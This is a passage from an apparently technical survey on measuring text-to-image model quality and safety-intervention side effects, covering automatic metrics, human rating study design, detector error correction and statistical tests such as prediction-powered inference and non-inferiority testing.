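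$$\mathrm{VQAScore}(v, t) = P\big(\text{yes} \mid v,\ \text{“Does this figure show } t\text{?”}\big)$$

Unlike CLIP, the model processes the image and the prompt together, so it is more likely to detect swapped colors. The method is also simpler than TIFA because it needs no list of questions.

VQAScore's simplicity makes it harder to interpret than TIFA. If an image gets nine of ten details right, TIFA gives it about 0.9 and shows which detail is wrong. VQAScore could give it 0.9 or 0.1, depending on how heavily the model penalizes one error, and doesn't identify the error. *CARINOX* (2025), which optimizes a generator's starting noise, cites evidence that VQAScore correlates better with human judgments than TIFA does, but that evidence comes from Lin and others, who developed VQAScore.

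### Preference models

Preference models predict which of two images people will choose. During training, the model sees pairs of images for the same prompt along with a person's choice. It learns a score $r$ for each image so that the probability of choosing image A over image B is roughly

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

ImageReward scores typically run from −2 to 2, according to *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025), a paper on improving image generation. People should prefer an image that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time. HPSv2 and PickScore, like HPS, are fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

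People may choose an image because it follows the prompt better, has fewer defects or looks nicer. A preference score combines all three, so it is useful for predicting choices but a poor measure of any one of them.

### Several metrics on the same ratings

Two recent comparisons test several metrics on the same human judgments. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares measures of realism, including its own, also called TRIG, which uses a network trained to recognize natural textures. For the first test, the researchers took images with human realness ratings from the RAISE collection (unrelated to the prompt-following method of the same name), sorted them by rating into 24 groups, and checked whether the more realistic groups had lower distances. In the second test, 24 people made 4,800 choices between images from ImageNet generators, picking the one with the more realistic texture.

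*HPSv3* (2025) introduces a preference model and compares it with older ones. The test sets include HPDv2, an established collection of human preferences, and HPDv3, which covers more recent generators.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as people did. For *TRIG*, these percentages come from the published Kendall correlations, ignoring ties. Guessing would give about 50% in every column. The pairs are groups of images in the first column, whole generators in the second and single images in the last two, so percentages can be compared only within a column.

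| Metric | RAISE: realness | ImageNet: texture | HPDv2: preference | HPDv3: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 38 | 36 | – | – |
| KID (kernel distance, Inception) | 55 | 53 | – | – |
| CMMD | 46 | 75 | – | – |
| Gram-MMD (DINOv2) | 75 | 72 | – | – |
| Gram-MMD (DC-AE) | 78 | 61 | – | – |
| TRIG | 80 | 81 | – | – |
| CLIP similarity (ViT-H/14) | – | – | 65 | 49 |
| Aesthetic predictor | – | – | 77 | 60 |
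| ImageReward | – | – | 74 | 59 |
| PickScore | – | – | 80 | 66 |
| HPSv2 | – | – | 83 | 65 |
| HPSv3 | – | – | 85 | 77 |

CMMD did well on the ImageNet generators but no better than guessing on RAISE. Gram-MMD, a texture measure from Napolitano and Nguyen's *Gram-MMD* (2026), did much better than CMMD on RAISE. It records which features of an image tend to occur together, regardless of where they are. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. An encoder trained for recognition learns to treat a sharp dog and a blurry dog as the same thing, so its final features lose information about sharpness and texture. The DINOv2 version of Gram-MMD uses features from an earlier layer, which may retain more of that information.

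TRIG's lead in both columns is less secure than it looks. The published correlations for the ImageNet test are consistent with a ranking of nine sources, which gives 36 pairs, and TRIG ordered 29 of them correctly to CMMD's 27. The human raters also judged texture, the property TRIG was designed to measure. Each reference set had only 1,000 images, so FID's result is weak evidence of how it performs with the tens of thousands that studies normally use.

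Xu and colleagues didn't test the Fréchet distance on DINOv2's final features, so that metric's strong 2023 result still needs a comparable test on newer generators.

### Content mistaken for realism

A distance between sets of images also depends on what the images show. Napolitano and Nguyen used real street scenes as the reference and compared them with computer-rendered street scenes and real photographs of cars. The rendered scenes were closer by CMMD. They count this as an error, which it is if CMMD is meant to measure only realism. But a general distance between sets should reflect the difference between a street and a single car.

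An intervention can cause the same confusion. If it makes a model generate fewer people and more landscapes, CMMD against photographs of people may rise even though the landscapes look real.

How well CLIP represents the subject also matters. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026), a study of medical images, found that CMMD rated a set of CT images as closer to real brain MRI scans than a weak MRI generator's output was, while FID gave the expected order. A newer metric may not be better on kinds of images that researchers haven't tested it on.

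### Pretty pictures and aging judges

The aesthetic predictor in the table matched 77% of human choices on HPDv2 without reading the prompt, more than ImageReward (74%) and CLIP similarity (65%). A large share of these choices must be predictable from the look of the image alone, so a preference model trained on them can give a high score to an attractive picture that leaves out part of the request. Training on HPS made images oversaturated in Hong and colleagues' experiments, and ImageReward often gave malformed images the higher score.

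An intervention could likewise raise ImageReward scores if it happened to make images glossier or compositions simpler, and the rise would hide any loss in adherence. A fall could mean only that the style had become plainer, so researchers need a separate measure of adherence to interpret either change.

All the older preference models did much worse on HPDv3 than on HPDv2. HPSv2's accuracy fell from 83% to 65%, and CLIP similarity fell to chance. Newer generators make fewer obvious mistakes, so the differences between images are subtler. HPDv3 may also contain closer pairs, but HPSv3 still predicts 77% of people's choices in it.

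HPSv3's 11-point lead on HPDv3 probably overstates how much better it would be on unfamiliar images, because it was trained on the same collection. It did less well on the test sets from two other preference models. On PickScore's test set it scored 72.8% to PickScore's 70.5%, and on ImageReward's it came second with 66.8%.

As with GenEval, this aging matters less for studies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 than for a company testing a safeguard on a current generator.

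### Vision-language models as judges

A general vision-language model can also judge images directly. It receives the prompt, one or two images and written criteria, and returns a score or a choice. Developers can ask about adherence, defects and beauty separately, which a single preference score doesn't allow. They can also replace the judge when a better model appears, but the old and new scores aren't comparable unless the new judge also grades the earlier images.

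*DynT2I-Eval* (2026) uses automatic evaluators to compare pairs of images from 12 text-to-image models on adherence, quality and aesthetics. In a check on 450 comparisons, people chose image A, image B or a tie, and their labels correlated at about 0.70 with the evaluators' decisions. With many comparisons, that is enough to rank models that differ clearly, but any single decision could easily be wrong.

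The agreement results call for caution because each case in the check included the evaluator's decision, which may have influenced the annotators if they could see it. The study also reports a relaxed measure that counts borderline cases as agreement when either the evaluator or the annotator chose "tie" and the other chose an image. If that rule covered every such case, an evaluator that always answered "tie" would agree with people perfectly.

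### Metrics that share an encoder with the generator

Some recent generators work in the feature space of a pretrained encoder that a metric may also use. SeFi-Image generates partly in a space built on DINOv2 features. When Seri and colleagues applied their method to SeFi-Image using COCO captions, the DINOv2 distance improved slightly, from 475.1 to 470.6, but CMMD worsened from 0.559 to 0.602. They describe CMMD as "the more independent of the two" for this generator.

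The concern is reasonable because the method moves the starting noise toward real images in a DINOv2 space, and the metric then measures closeness to real images in DINOv2 features. An image could therefore score better without looking better to anyone.

But the disagreement doesn't prove that the DINOv2 distance was biased, because the two metrics also disagreed about another method on Scale-RAE, a generator built on a different encoder, SigLIP 2. There the DINOv2 distance improved from 470.7 to 462.4, while CMMD worsened from 0.570 to 0.729. Human ratings would be needed to show which metric was right in either case.

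For most erasure studies, the concern applies to CMMD instead, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. DINOv2 is more independent of that model.

### Tests on safety-tuned models

None of the comparisons with human ratings in this section included a safety-tuned model. The nearest substitute is the early-stopped version of Muse, but stopping early mainly leaves images unfinished, whereas a safety intervention can remove an object, alter a body or damage only the concepts close to the erased one.

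Safety researchers use some of the newer metrics. EraseEval reports CMMD for eleven erasure methods, and several studies report ImageReward, but they don't check these scores against people's ratings of the same images.

EraseBench comes closest to testing this. The base model had better Gecko scores than UCE and AdvUnlearn, and participants preferred it too. This agreement supports the direction of Gecko's scores, but two altered models are too few to show whether a drop in score twice as large looks twice as bad to people.

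## How can a safety study combine automatic scores with human ratings?

A safety study can score all its images automatically, have people rate a random sample, and use their ratings to correct the automatic result. The arithmetic is simple, but the correction depends on the quality of the human ratings, and measuring rare harms requires a surprisingly large sample.

### Designing the human study

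Published human studies often omit details that readers need to judge them. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found that 20 included a human evaluation. Of those 20, 18 gave the number of samples, but only four said how many ratings each sample received, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

Their own protocol starts with the wording. In a pilot with 200 images, they tried one set of questions with general labels and another that spelled out what each answer meant, for example by asking whether an image looked AI-generated or real. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

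$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement among the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The specific wording raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched the text. Even the higher values are low, so each image needs several ratings.

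The choice of raters also affected the results. Crowdworkers screened only for age, consent and a good record on earlier tasks spent 12 seconds per image. They rated the realism of Stable Diffusion's images at 3.81 out of 5 and that of real photographs at 4.78. Workers with the platform's "Master" status spent 25 seconds per image and gave ratings of 2.65 and 4.58. The gap between real and generated images was about half as large in the faster group's ratings, and careless raters could similarly hide the damage from a safety intervention.

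When Otani and colleagues sampled only a few of the 60 ratings they had for each image, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than real photographs on matching the text. They put the number of prompts needed at more than 500 in one place and more than 100 in another. The number depends on how different the models are. A base model and its altered copy are probably more alike than the four models in that study, so a safety study may need more prompts.

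Otani and colleagues prefer absolute ratings to comparisons, because baselines go out of date and a model can win because its opponent is weak. They acknowledge that comparisons are easier for raters and more consistent. Paired comparisons make more sense for measuring utility, where the aim is to find out whether the altered model is worse than a particular base model. Absolute ratings of a subset would also show whether either model performs well.

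The preference study by Yang and colleagues is a good template. They generated both sets of images from the same starting noise, hid the models' identities and randomized which set appeared on the left. Raters could declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. A safety study should ask raters about realism and prompt adherence separately, with written criteria for each.

### Human studies of erasure

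Human studies in erasure papers vary greatly in size. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), which introduces an erasure method meant to work for any starting noise, includes one of the two largest. The human study's design is almost the same as that of Komaei Koma and colleagues.

| Study | Raters | Material | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* | 13 | about 170 ratings each | same artist, from 1 to 5 |
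| Amara and colleagues | 11 | 50 pairs each | quality, distortions and match to the text |
| Konovalova and colleagues | 2 | 120 images per concept | object present or not |
| Kil and colleagues | 20 | 400 images, about four votes each | four labels for harm and relevance |
| *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* | 5 | 20,000 images | nude or not |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues | 5 | 22,000 images | nude or not |

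Konovalova and colleagues did not tell their two raters whether the intervention was active, and they describe the test as a targeted check rather than a full human evaluation. The study by Amara and colleagues is the only one of the six in which people compared the quality of images that the intervention should not have affected. The other five can support claims about erasure but provide much less evidence about utility.

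Raters of harmful images also need protection. Komaei Koma and colleagues obtained ethics approval, told the students that the images were generated and could contain nudity, and asked for their consent. But consent doesn't limit how much a rater sees. If the five students divided the work equally, each viewed 4,400 images and labeled about 585 of them nude. For violence or gore, researchers should limit the number of images per session, blur each image until the rater chooses to view it, and let raters stop without losing pay.

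### Correcting a flag rate

A detector's flag rate mixes harmful images that the detector caught with harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. Suppose people have labeled enough images to estimate both error rates. If $q$ is the flag rate, $s$ the share of harmful images that the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags, the true share of harmful images is

$$r = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

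If a detector flags 1.2% of a model's images, catches 70% of harmful ones and clears 99.5% of harmless ones, its false-alarm rate is 0.5%. The corrected rate of harmful images is then (0.012 − 0.005) / (0.70 − 0.005), or about 1.0%. Among 10,000 images, about 101 would be harmful. The detector would flag roughly 70 of those and 50 harmless ones, for a total of 120 flags.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

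| False-alarm rate | Corrected rate of harmful images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.71% |
| 0.25% | 1.36% |
| 0.5% | 1.01% |
| 1.0% | 0.29% |
| 1.2% | 0% |

By comparison, the share of harmful images that the detector catches has little effect on the corrected rate. Lowering that share from 70% to 60% moves the rate only to 1.18%, and raising it to 80% moves the rate only to 0.88%.

Estimating the false-alarm rate precisely requires many harmless images. If people confirm that 1,000 images are harmless and the detector flags five of them, the estimate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 1.16%. The corrected rate could then be from about 0.1% to 1.5%, even if the 70% figure were exact.

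The error rates must also be measured on the same kind of images as those in the study. Alam and colleagues measured false alarms of 10% and misses of 11% for their pair of detectors. Applying those rates to a flag rate of 1.2% gives an impossible corrected rate of −11%. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of harmless images would flag about 10% of a set that is nearly all harmless, not 1.2%, so the error rates don't carry over.

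Error rates can also change with the generator. *TEA* reports that NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images that unmodified FLUX.1-dev produced from one set of adversarial prompts, while LLaVA-Guard rated only 11.50% of them unsafe. If LLaVA-Guard's ratings were correct, NudeNet wrongly flagged at least about 64% of the harmless images. In the examples *TEA* shows from the model after erasure, the people were clothed and NudeNet had flagged shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. An intervention that changes clothing or poses could therefore change the false-alarm rate, so researchers should measure that rate separately for the base model and the altered one.

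### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe a more general correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It works for any automatic score that estimates a human rating for each image. The researcher computes the average score on a large set of images, measures how far the score is off on a smaller set that people have rated, and subtracts the average error:

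$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

Here $g$ is the automatic score, the $\tilde x_i$ are the $N$ images without human ratings, and $y_j$ is the human rating of image $x_j$ in the smaller set of $n$. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{g-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_g}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{g-y}$ is the variance of the errors and $\sigma^2_g$ the variance of the automatic scores.

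Suppose an automatic judge gives 10,000 images an average score of 0.80 for prompt adherence. On 300 other images that people also rated, the judge's scores are 0.05 higher than people's on average, so the corrected average is 0.75. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for the differences between the judge's scores and people's, and 0.35 for the judge's scores, the 95% margin of error is ±0.035. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.40, the 300 ratings alone would give a margin of ±0.045. Matching the smaller margin without the judge would require about 510 human-rated images.

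The method requires a fair sample, but the score itself can be inaccurate or biased. The basic version assumes that both sets of images come from the same population, so the researcher can't ask people to rate only the suspicious images. The score must also be independent of the ratings used to correct it, because an automatic judge tuned on the same 300 images would appear more accurate than it is.

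An automatic score that predicts human ratings poorly can make the basic estimate less precise than human ratings alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) therefore uses a version that multiplies the automatic score by a weight $\lambda$ wherever it appears. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the human ratings. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight never makes it less precise than human ratings alone.

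With a very large automatic sample and the best weight, the variance falls to $1 - \rho^2$ of its value for human ratings alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the automatic score $g$ and the ratings. On Hu and colleagues' 800 images, the rank correlations with human ratings were 0.33 for CLIP score and 0.60 for TIFA. If the ordinary correlations are similar, CLIP score would reduce the number of human ratings needed by about 11% and TIFA by about 36%. FID can't serve as $g$ because it has no value for a single image.

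The savings are also small for rare harms. In the earlier case with 1% harmful images, 500 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about ±0.9 percentage points, and adding the detector would reduce it to about ±0.8. Researchers should therefore calculate the sample size before recruiting raters, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for this.

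### When people find no harmful images

If people check 300 random images and find none harmful, the true rate could still be about 1%. At a rate of $p$, the chance of finding none among $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 images the limit is 1%, and indeed 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 images without a single harmful one.

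The rule assumes independent images and raters who miss nothing. Twenty images from each of 15 prompts are less informative than one from each of 300, because a prompt that fails once will often fail again. If raters overlooked a fifth of the harmful images, the limit for 300 images would be 1.25%.

*VisualErase* (2026), which presents an erasure method, counts an attack as successful only if the image shows recognizable explicit anatomy. On 83 labeled images, this test had no false alarms among 64 negatives but missed four of 19 positives. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/64, or 4.7%.

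By the same test, none of the 118 attacks on the finished model succeeded, though NudeNet flagged 36 of the images, including some of armor and puppets. By the rule of three, up to 2.5% of attacks could still produce an image that the test would count. Since the test caught only 15 of the 19 positives (79%), the limit for explicit images is closer to 3.2%, which is much lower than the 31% that NudeNet flagged.

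### Testing whether utility is preserved

Safety papers often treat a small change in FID or CLIP score as no change. Konovalova and colleagues write that both scores "remain nearly unchanged" after their method removes nudity: FID rose from 31.63 to 31.91 and CLIP score fell from 31.59 to 31.50. That may well be true, but they don't say how large a change would have counted as a loss. When the method removed seven kinds of harm at once, FID improved to 30.44 while CLIP score fell to 30.75, and readers have no rule for weighing the gain against the loss.

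A better approach is to set the largest acceptable loss before generating the images, and to claim that utility is preserved only if the data rule out a larger loss. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It requires evidence that any loss is acceptably small, whereas an ordinary significance test can find "no significant difference" simply because the study was too small.

Suppose a company requires people to prefer the altered model's image at least 45% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Raters prefer it 48% of the time. With one vote on each of 400 prompts, the lower 95% confidence limit is 43.9%, so the study has not shown that utility is preserved. With 1,600 prompts, the limit is 45.9%, and the model passes. With 10,000 prompts, there is clear evidence that the altered model is worse than the base model, but the loss is still within the company's limit.

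If the two models were truly equal, about 620 prompts, or 1,860 votes at three per prompt, would give an 80% chance of passing this test. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 for a task that took a median of 18 seconds, or about $10 an hour. At that rate, the study would cost $93 plus platform fees and take about nine hours of rating. Cost is therefore a weak reason to skip human ratings of benign images, at least for one or two models. A stricter limit of 48% would need about 3,900 prompts.

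Choosing the limit is the difficult part. A limit on FID would be arbitrary because nobody has established how large a change in FID people notice. A limit on human preference, or on the share of correct answers in a structured evaluation, is easier to defend. If the intervention removes nudity, researchers should also set a limit for prompts about people.

### Checks and what they cost

Several inexpensive checks address failures that FID, CLIP score and flag rates are known to miss:

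| Check | Known failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out metric | Goodhart effect | another pass over existing images |
| Collapse test on risky prompts | collapse counted as safety | a model's label for each image, and people to check some labels |
| Prompts close to the erased concept | damage to related concepts | new prompts and images for each concept |
| Fixed reference set | FIDs that aren't comparable | rerunning the competing methods |
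| Several seeds per prompt | selection on noise | 20 seeds require 20 times as many images |
| Structured evaluation | wrong counts and swapped attributes | about six questions per image with TIFA |
| Human labels for a random sample | detector error | raters' time and exposure to harmful images |

A held-out metric takes little computing, but researchers have to avoid tuning their method on it. If they revise the method until a poor score improves, they need another held-out metric.

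Prompts close to the erased concept take more work to choose because they differ for every concept. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested the erasure of nudity with prompts such as "a person" instead of "a nude person". The erasure method AGE lowered SD-Turbo's CLIP score on these prompts from 24.0 to 22.2 on a 100-point scale, while its FID on COCO rose only from 24.1 to 24.8. Konovalova and colleagues erased Snoopy and tested five other concepts. CLIP score fell by 1.3 points for Mickey and by 0.2 to 0.6 for the other four, so a study that tested only dogs and Pikachu would have missed the largest drop.

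With a fixed reference set, most of the computation goes into running the competing models again. Once the images exist, calculating FID against both real photographs and the base model's output adds little computation.

A study can use fewer seeds when the differences between methods are large. Kil and colleagues repeated their test on 151 adversarial prompts three times. The base model's safety rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, while their own method's averaged 96.5% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. One run is enough to distinguish them, but not to rank two methods that differ by three points.

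One person can do a first version of the collapse test without a model by looking through 100 random images from the risky prompts, which takes a few minutes. If none of them has collapsed, the rule of three puts the collapse rate on those prompts below about 3%.
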